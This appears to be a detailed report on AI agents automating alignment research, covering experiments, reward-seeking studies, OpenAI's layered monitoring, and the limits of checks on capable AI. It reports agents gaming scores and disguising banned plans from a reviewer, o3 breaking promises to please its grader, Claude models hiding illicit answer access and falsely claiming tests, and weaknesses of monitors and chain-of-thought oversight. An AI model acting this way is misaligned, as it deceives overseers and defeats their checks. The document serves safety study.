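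The agents also found four ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. They trained models from many random starting points and kept the ones that happened to score best. They also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. The authors had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

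The results transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and tested them on math and coding. The best one worked on both, while the other worked on math but not on coding. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect that they applied the idea badly, and they tried only one way of applying it. But a safety plan needs methods that work on production models, and the agents' near-perfect score on the chat data did not lead to a clear improvement there.

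*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and vulnerability to some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules). The agent did better than methods that do not adjust based on their own results.

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered ten such failures, including deception and power seeking. For each one, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents never saw the test questions, and one benchmark was completely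 hidden from them.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The methods the authors selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behavior in another. This is better evidence of transfer than the April experiment produced, although the models were still small.

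For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and for each of these the agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

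An agent still cost far less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour in model usage fees compared with $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this leaves out the computing power used for training.

An AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of the methods reported as best came from an attempt the monitor had caught. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, November 2026) used another precaution against fitting a method to its test. It let an agent check its work repeatedly on 338 questions while repairing a model, but used 337 others only after the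 agent had committed to a final version.

As a side effect, the August methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's checks were too coarse to stop this because, as Chen and colleagues explain, their test could reliably catch only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A developer might well refuse to use a method that made its product this much worse.

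The trial mentioned earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an unfinished Claude Opus 4.8, came closest to the plan of aligning stronger AI in steps. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Pachocki worries that such training can undo good values.

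### Research that is harder to score

Agents have done less well at interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Safety plans need this research because a model's behavior may not reveal its goals. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the part of a model that represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents chose from 131,072 features produced by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, many of which match a recognizable concept. An agent wrote test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted the one it thought was right.

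The best of the ten agents scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. Agents almost matched the experts at finding features that responded to the concept and ignored similar text, such as English sentences about Portuguese (92.9 against 98.9). They did much worse at finding features that made the model produce the concept when strengthened (31.5 against 57.8). They also often misread their own measurements. These are serious weaknesses for safety work, because a feature can respond to deception but have little influence on whether the model deceives.

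Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores closely followed their general capability. Stronger models released since the test will probably score higher. But the correlation also suggests that interpretability skill comes with general capability, so a developer that holds off on building more capable models may not be able to get that skill first.

Comparisons with human experts can also overstate the agents' abilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that explains circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task inside a model. Its explanations looked competitive with earlier human ones, but the paper warns against judging agents by whether they reproduce known results. One problem is that a model may have memorized the published explanation, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*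 (2026) points out. The same paper notes that researchers had already used agents for open-ended interpretability experiments in 2025, but that explaining circuits still largely requires people. According to the November review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), current tools for looking inside models give interpretability agents no clear gains.

The experiments had mixed results on whether agents need people to tell them what to try. In April, agents did better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they settled on a few similar ideas. In August, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made no difference. In October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people were still pivotal in creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas.

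One likely reason is that the August agents had a fixed target and a survey of the literature, whereas anyone creating a benchmark has to decide what the target should be. Wen and colleagues expect choosing the target to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing methods. Agents do not seem ready to do this too. *Aligning Autoresearch* also found that they were not good enough at identifying where an AI had gamed its metric.

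### Why Carlsmith would automate experiments first

Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual research is part of a longer ranking of work by how easily people can check it. Work with a single clear number to improve is the easiest to check, followed by what he calls "normal science" and, last, conceptual research. In normal science, experts judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the data. He includes mathematics in this category because people are good at checking proofs.

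This division depends on how people check the work, regardless of how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. Most empirical alignment research is normal science, for example a study of whether auditors can find a goal researchers hid in a model. Conceptual alignment research includes threat models, safety cases and proposals that nobody can test yet.

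The April and August experiments involved the easiest kind of research, since the agents had a number to improve. Carlsmith is also reasonably optimistic about normal science, but the interpretability results are a better test of that, and so far they are less encouraging.

Carlsmith has several reasons for automating empirical research first. The sciences have a good record of telling right answers from wrong ones, while philosophers and futurists still disagree about basic questions. Alignment researchers also have unusually good conditions for experiments, because they can look inside a model, change it and retest it at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability research needs. And if people can check a result directly, they don't need to trust the AI that produced it as much. He still finds it scary to use AI that might be scheming, even for this work.

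His most important reason is that experiments can improve the methods people use to check everything else. For example, a developer could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, and physicists from other fields could then try to reach those results with the AI's help. If they succeeded, that would be evidence that their way of supervising the AI works even on questions they cannot judge themselves. Researchers could also train a model on easy problems and see how it behaves on harder ones they can still check. This would help them predict its behavior on problems too hard to check.

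Weak-to-strong supervision is research of this kind, so the April experiment matters beyond its narrow task. Wen and colleagues think a general solution would help automate research that nobody can score. The failed attempt on a production model shows that the agents had not found one.

Carlsmith thinks people could build an AI that does conceptual research without first doing much of that research themselves, just as engineers could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics. He therefore does not consider the approach circular. He is only cautiously optimistic, though, because a safety case is partly conceptual, and someone has to judge what the experiments together show about the risk. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the overall assessment can be overconfident even when the individual results are correct.

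### Why capability research may speed up more

In the June preprint *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) expects automation to favor capability research, which has clear measures of success that AI can train on, such as whether code runs or a math answer is correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Lermen thinks alignment research mostly lacks such measures because honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define and score.

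A model can also behave well only because it has noticed it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's internal activity showed signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. An AI could therefore raise a model's safety score by making it better at recognizing tests. In the Opus 4.8 trial, the researchers tried to prevent this by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being tested.

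The experiments partly contradict Lermen. The August agents had usable measures for ten alignment faults, and their improvements carried over to benchmarks they had never seen. Lermen also says that models can't fake high performance on capability measures, but the agents found four ways to fake the April score, which measured ordinary performance. Carlsmith expects problems like this to slow down capability research too, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve them. He also points out that a bad result in capability research may waste a training run, whereas one in a safety case could lead to a catastrophe.

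Lermen's broader prediction fits the results better, since agents have done best on safety work with a clear score. Chen and colleagues share his concern about speed. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each required only half an hour of training. But some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing each fix would then take days too. They fear that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

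None of this shows how much AI has sped up either kind of research. The SWE-bench scores show rapid progress, but not that automated research caused it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that delegating AI development to AI is speeding up the company's work. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude now writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Like the hours that OpenAI's agents work, these figures measure activity more than progress, and some of the code presumably serves safety research. The safety experiments show how well agents did on chosen problems, but not how much faster the whole field is moving.

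Lermen also worries that AI will produce more than people can supervise. He imagines 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could cover about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of agents grew with the world's computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million to one in four years.

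These numbers are far from those in the experiments. Lermen writes that Wen and colleagues ran thousands of agents in parallel, but they report running nine. They also say that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than proposing the solutions would have, although they expect this to change as ideas become harder to check. People don't have to read everything, either. In the August study, each attempt came with a short paper describing the method. At 15 minutes per paper, one person could read all 1,601 in about ten weeks, and the ten winning methods mattered most.

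Checking for cheating was harder, because it meant reading the full record of each agent's work. Even with only a few agents working on each problem, the records were so long that the AI monitor had to read them in pieces. This supports Lermen's point that people will have to rely on AI to supervise automated research.

Lermen also argues that a lead in capability research would compound. If AI improves at a rate proportional to its current research ability, that ability grows exponentially. He acknowledges that this model ignores slow experiments, limited hardware and the possibility that good ideas become harder to find. But small differences in growth rates could matter a lot. If the output of capability research doubled every six months and that of safety research every year, the ratio of safety to capability work would halve each year.

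### How an uneven speedup changes the balance

A modest difference in how much AI speeds up safety and capability research can have a large effect on the balance between them. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers, and AI makes the safety researchers twice as productive and the capability researchers four times as productive. The company now does as much safety work as 100 people did before, and as much capability work as 3,800 did. The amount of safety work has doubled, but the ratio of safety to capability work has fallen from 1:19 to 1:38.

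To restore the old ratio, the company would have to put about 95 of its 1,000 researchers, or 9.5%, on safety. The share it needs depends only on the ratio of the capability speedup to the safety speedup.

| Capability speedup divided by safety speedup | Share of researchers needed on safety to keep the ratio at 1 in 19 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 34.5% |

A starting share of 5% is fairly generous by industry standards. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Those figures count all employees, so the share among researchers may be higher.

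The speedups of four and two are made up, but a low figure for safety is plausible even if AI is excellent at experiments. Suppose safety researchers spend half their time on experiments and half on conceptual work. If AI made the experiments ten times as fast but did not help with the conceptual work, the research overall would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Carlsmith's plan to use experiments to automate conceptual research would help most with the conceptual half.

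The example also leaves out how much work the safety problem needs. Suppose it needs 500 researcher-years, and dangerous AI was 12 years away before the speedup. The original 50 safety researchers would have finished in ten years. If AI doubled their speed, they would finish in five, but if it also made capabilities advance four times as fast, dangerous AI would arrive in three, so the speedup would make them too late. If the problem needed only 200 researcher-years, they would finish in two years, still in time despite the uneven speedup.

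Computing power could favor either safety or capability research. Four times as much capability work may not produce four times as much progress if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Many safety experiments need less computing power, so a shortage might slow them less. But as AI agents do more of the research, how a company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities will matter more than how it divides its staff. A company could keep 10% of its staff on safety but give their agents very little computing power.

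Some results also help with both safety and capabilities. A method that stops models from gaming their scores makes them safer and more useful for capability research. If 5% of the capability work in the example also helped with safety, the ratio would start at about 1 in 10 and fall to about 1 in 13, a much smaller drop. Safety research can speed up capabilities in the same way, although Carlsmith thinks this effect is probably small compared with the resources companies already spend on capabilities.

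## Can AI-made evidence of safety be trusted?

If AI agents produce more safety research than people can read, developers will have to base safety cases on results that AI produced and other AI checked. Such results can mislead because the AI made a mistake nobody noticed, because it learned in training to produce work that scores well, or because it is deliberately deceiving people to pursue its own goals. Only the last of these requires scheming, so showing that a model isn't scheming would not be enough to show that its research is reliable.

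### Honest errors that people cannot spot

Bowkis and colleagues focus on honest mistakes rather than scheming. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if people's judgment about it is systematically flawed. An example is judging how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about a much larger one. An AI that learns such tasks from human feedback learns what people approve of, even where their judgment is wrong.

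Human research contains errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. Eventually, a safety argument may rest on concepts that people cannot understand.

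Many of today's errors are easier to catch. When testers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely claimed to have finished them in 29% of samples. Anyone who knows a task is impossible can see the claim is false, but a researcher who asks whether a new model is safe doesn't know the answer in advance.

Correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find evidence that a model isn't scheming, and each finding is three times as likely if the model is honest as if it is scheming. A reader who starts from even odds and treats the papers as independent will put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 59,000. But if all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, together they may be no stronger evidence than one paper, in which case the chance is 1 in 4. Automated research makes this mistake more likely, because copies of one model may write all the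 papers, and there may be too many papers for anyone to trace what they have in common.

Shared faults weaken oversight in the same way. If a monitor misses 10% of sabotage, adding a second monitor with unrelated weaknesses cuts the misses to 1%, while adding a copy of the first leaves them near 10%. An overseer trained the same way as the model it watches could do even worse. If a flaw in the reward led the model to treat some harmful shortcut as acceptable, it may have done the same to the overseer, which would then approve the shortcut without any intention to collude. A model from another developer would probably be a more independent check, though developers train on much of the same text with similar methods.

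### Work shaped to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things current AI routinely does to score well, including training on the test set and downplaying problems. An agent that downplays problems in a safety study would give its developers the result they hoped for.

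In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behavior changed too. To change the belief, they trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test.

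The design depends on the conflict between the grader and the users, because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. The documents also never described how AI behaves, so the model had no example to imitate.

The researchers began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. As the run went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents.

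They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

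The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before seeing any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. The large change came from the belief that honesty would score well. A tester who saw only the 9% would have concluded that the model nearly always kept its promise. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

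Versions of o3 sometimes pursued the grader's approval without any such documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an example. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

These results come from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and released models also receive safety training. The method did pass a useful check on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points before the training to 86 after it in one model, and from 2 to 15 in the other.

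*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the main finding on Olmo 3, whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only in some conditions, or only when a model receives more of it. The documents may also have failed to influence the model as intended, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

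### Why reward-seeking spreads during training

A trait can become more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and in 30 of them it reasons about what the grader will accept. The grader accepts 18 of those 30 (60%) and 28 of the other 70 (40%), so the trait appears in 18 of the 46 accepted answers, or 39%. If training makes the next batch resemble the accepted answers, the trait rises to 39% in that batch, and another round takes it to 49%.

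*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. In the example, the change is 0.042 divided by 0.46, or about nine percentage points. The paper also simulated training with a reward that did not depend on the trait. The trait spread when it happened to accompany high-quality actions and declined when it accompanied poor ones. If no available action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

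Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it in several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. Working out what the grader will reward helps on almost any task, unlike a trick that only passes one kind of coding test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough.

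This is a problem for automated alignment research, because a general AI researcher needs varied training. Measuring the pressures may also help developers change the part of training that causes bad behavior, instead of penalizing the behavior after it appears. Penalties alone are risky because a reward-seeking model may learn only that the grader now penalizes that behavior.

### Deliberate distortion

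An AI that wanted to mislead its developers could choose where to put its errors. A careless researcher makes mistakes in both important and unimportant work, but a saboteur needs only one error, in the result developers use to decide whether a model is safe to use. A low average error rate should therefore give developers little reassurance. Anthropic's warning that AI may have manipulated much of the key evidence is about this kind of deliberate error.

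Reward-seeking can hide a conflict between a model's goals and its developers'. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may please its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It would then have no reason to keep behaving well once the grader could no longer affect it.

There is more evidence that models can deceive in this way than that they are inclined to. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, but mostly in trials where testers had told it to evade monitoring. Models have also deceived without such instructions in some cases. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then tried to keep its result from looking suspicious. Hiding cheating on a task falls short of pursuing a long-term plan to corrupt safety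 research.

### How OpenAI's monitoring system works

OpenAI's monitoring system is a large working example of AI oversight of AI. Classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. The system has several layers because examining everything closely would take too much computing power.

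If the system finds that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because unresolved doubt leads to a pause, and the AI isn't given a chance to argue against it.

The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI later added similar monitoring for customers' use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

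The layers save money, but sabotage can be missed at more than one of them. If classifiers caught 90% of sabotage and investigators recognized 90% of what reached them, the system would catch 81%. Staff come last and normally see only what AI has already flagged. OpenAI's August description of the system gives no rates for missed sabotage or false alarms, so an outsider can't tell how reassuring a day without alerts should be.

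### Written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence

The investigators rely partly on the chain of thought. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak 2025), this has worked because today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and because they struggle to leave information out even when told to. OpenAI tried to keep the reasoning informative by not rewarding or penalizing its content, so that training would give models no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. It also hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users, mainly because a company that displays the reasoning comes under pressure to make it presentable.

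Pachocki gives several reasons why OpenAI can nevertheless rely on this method less than it used to. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve harder problems without writing anything down. Korbak warns that reasoning could drift away from readable English, or move out of language and into a model's internal calculations.

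OpenAI's results for Astra show the difficulty. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol. It was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its assigned task. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

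Both findings may be right, but the decline in monitoring makes the improvement in alignment harder to measure, because fewer flags are good evidence of better behavior only if the monitor catches about the same share of misbehavior in both models. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, raising 80 flags. If Astra misbehaved 80 times and the monitor caught half, it would raise 40. Flags would have halved while misbehavior fell by only a fifth. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that the real gap is this large. OpenAI also has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, and has seen no sign of messages concealed in Astra's reasoning.

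A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even without deliberate concealment. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, although neither the prompts nor the model's writing had mentioned grading. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment besides reading the chain of thought.

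### Which checks survive a more capable AI

A person or a weak model can check a much more capable AI's work if checking it is easier than doing it, or if the correct answer is already known. The remedies differ mainly in how often one of these conditions holds.

Developers can use weaker models as checkers, which they often trust because these models lack the ability to scheme effectively. Training can make such a model a much better checker. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models that had a behavior hidden in their instructions. After training, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

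But with simpler rewards, the auditors themselves learned to please their grader by inventing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing to find. They also cite AuditBench, a benchmark on which auditing systems in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. A weaker checker can still catch plain violations, such as access to a forbidden file, however capable the AI it checks becomes, but it will increasingly miss subtle faults in research it doesn't understand.

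People can check a random sample of an agent's work. If 1% of its reports contain a serious fault, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the reviewer recognizes only a tenth of the faults they see, their chance of finding one falls to 26%. If only one report in a set of a million contains sabotage, the chance that the reviewer's 300 include it is 0.03%. Spot checks are therefore good for estimating the rate of ordinary errors, but poor at finding rare sabotage or faults beyond the reviewer's understanding.

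Splitting a hard question into easier ones, as in the debates in Google DeepMind's amplified oversight, could let people check more than they can now. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough for a whole safety assessment. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, and no existing method is good at combining uncertain answers that share the same weaknesses.

Formal proofs are the most trustworthy kind of AI-made evidence, because a simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof in a suitable language, even if a superintelligence wrote it. Developers could use such a proof to show that the software confining an AI blocks certain connections, provided that the hardware works as assumed. Someone still has to check that the proven statement is the one that matters. Nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" as a mathematical statement, so proof can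 support containment much more than trust in a model's values.

Interpretability might reveal goals that a model never writes down, and it need not become less useful as models become more persuasive. It is unknown whether it will work on very capable models. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an encouraging essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In one open model, Cammarata found that about 90% of neurons seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures of concepts. If this holds generally, whole networks may be easier to understand than researchers had assumed, though Africa regards it as a working hypothesis. Even if researchers knew what each neuron does, they would still have the harder job of working out what millions of them do together.

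AI will probably have to do much of that work, so the question of trust comes up again. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model to answer questions about another model, such as whether it has an objective it would not disclose. The overseer would learn from a large collection of experiments and from tasks with verified answers. For each question, it would have to state a criterion that people can test and produce data that meets that criterion, so people would not have to rely on its opinion alone. In July 2026 this was a research plan, and there was no finished system to evaluate.

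Problems with known answers are the best way to test all of these checkers except formal proof. Because the answers don't depend on the reviewer's ability, such tests can still work when the AI is more capable than the people running them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after an AI's training data ended, or questions that an expert can judge but the people supervising the AI cannot. One team could also have an AI hide errors in a set of papers for another team to look for with AI help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* relies on a similar advantage, since it uses benchmarks to measure whether a repair worked, and an agent can't raise its benchmark score by being persuasive.

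Such tests have two weaknesses against a very capable AI. First, people can plant only the faults that they or their tools can think of. Second, a reward-seeking model will do its best work when it believes someone is grading it, so a high score may not carry over to research that nobody can score. One way to check for this is to change the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, but they are unsure it will work on future models, which may notice the change and hide their real preferences. Developers also can't safely run the most important test, which is to give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it behaves well.

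## Would a developer notice in time that its AI had crossed the threshold?

A developer would probably notice that AI was speeding up its research, but perhaps only after months. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about twice their earlier pace since October 2025.

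To judge whether AI has reached a threshold for automating research, developers test models on research tasks, compare them with staff, ask staff how much AI helps, and track how fast overall capability is rising. The first three could give a warning before progress accelerates. The trend in capability measures the acceleration itself, so it gives a signal only once that acceleration has begun.

### Tests on research tasks

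OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists five tests of self-improvement. Models have to fix broken research experiments, write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and solve problems from machine learning competitions.

The first test is probably the closest to real research. It consists of 41 bugs from experiments inside OpenAI, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI judged this below its indicative threshold for High. It expects debugging to improve earlier than other research skills, because fixing a bug often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new.

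Six of the 41 tasks test alignment auditing. The model has to rediscover misbehavior or faulty training environments that OpenAI found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. A higher total score can therefore mean that a model is more dangerous, more useful for safety, or both. The total doesn't show which, since a model that solved 32 tasks could have solved all six auditing tasks or none of them. Separate scores would help show whether auditing skill arrives before general research skill. OpenAI would need more than six auditing tasks for this, because each one moves the auditing score by 17 percentage points.

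Success on small tasks may not carry over to large ones. The test that asks an AI to train a language model uses a single chip, and OpenAI notes that doing well on it does not show that the AI can design and run training at the frontier.

Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI dropped one older test because models were getting close to the maximum score, and another because some of its problems were unsolvable under test conditions. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that it hoped to develop new ways of assessing research ability, especially as its current ones saturated. A low score on a hard test is good evidence that a model is below a threshold, but the test can't provide that evidence once every new model scores near the maximum, which tends to happen just as models approach the threshold.

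### How Astra's rating fits with the research intern

OpenAI published Astra's results on September 3, 2026, three days before it announced that it had an automated research intern. The results and the announcement can both be true. An intern sounds like the assistant in OpenAI's definition of High, but that definition requires more than doing well-defined tasks under direction. A system could count as an intern without reaching High if it completed some tasks that take a person several days but failed on a fifth of difficult bugs.

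OpenAI also rated Astra on test scores, which, like its figures on agent use, don't measure how much more its researchers accomplish.

The High rating came ten weeks after the announcement of the intern, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra High and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High.

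If OpenAI was late in recognizing High, the delay probably did little harm. The main requirement at that level is strong security, which these models already needed because of their cybersecurity abilities. A similar delay at Critical would be more serious, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt there.

### Comparing models with staff, and asking staff

Comparing a model with staff can reveal weaknesses that a test misses. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) found the model well below the company's own engineers. In the examples it gave, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking enough, said it had tested some work end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

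These failings would be serious in a colleague and are more worrying in an AI that does safety research, but the model could still be speeding research up. An unreliable assistant can save people a lot of time if they can check its work faster than they could do it themselves.

METR made a similar point in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that this argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

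METR also found the evidence weak. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk because it had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and poor framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no," which can matter in a small survey, since one answer among ten is worth ten percentage points.

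METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer can't use the absence of public reports to decide whether a model is safe to release, and there will never be public reports about a model that stays inside the company.

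Staff estimates have since risen sharply. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the employees voted with emoji and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. An experiment having staff do some of their work without AI would be more reliable, but software developers have become reluctant to take part in such studies.

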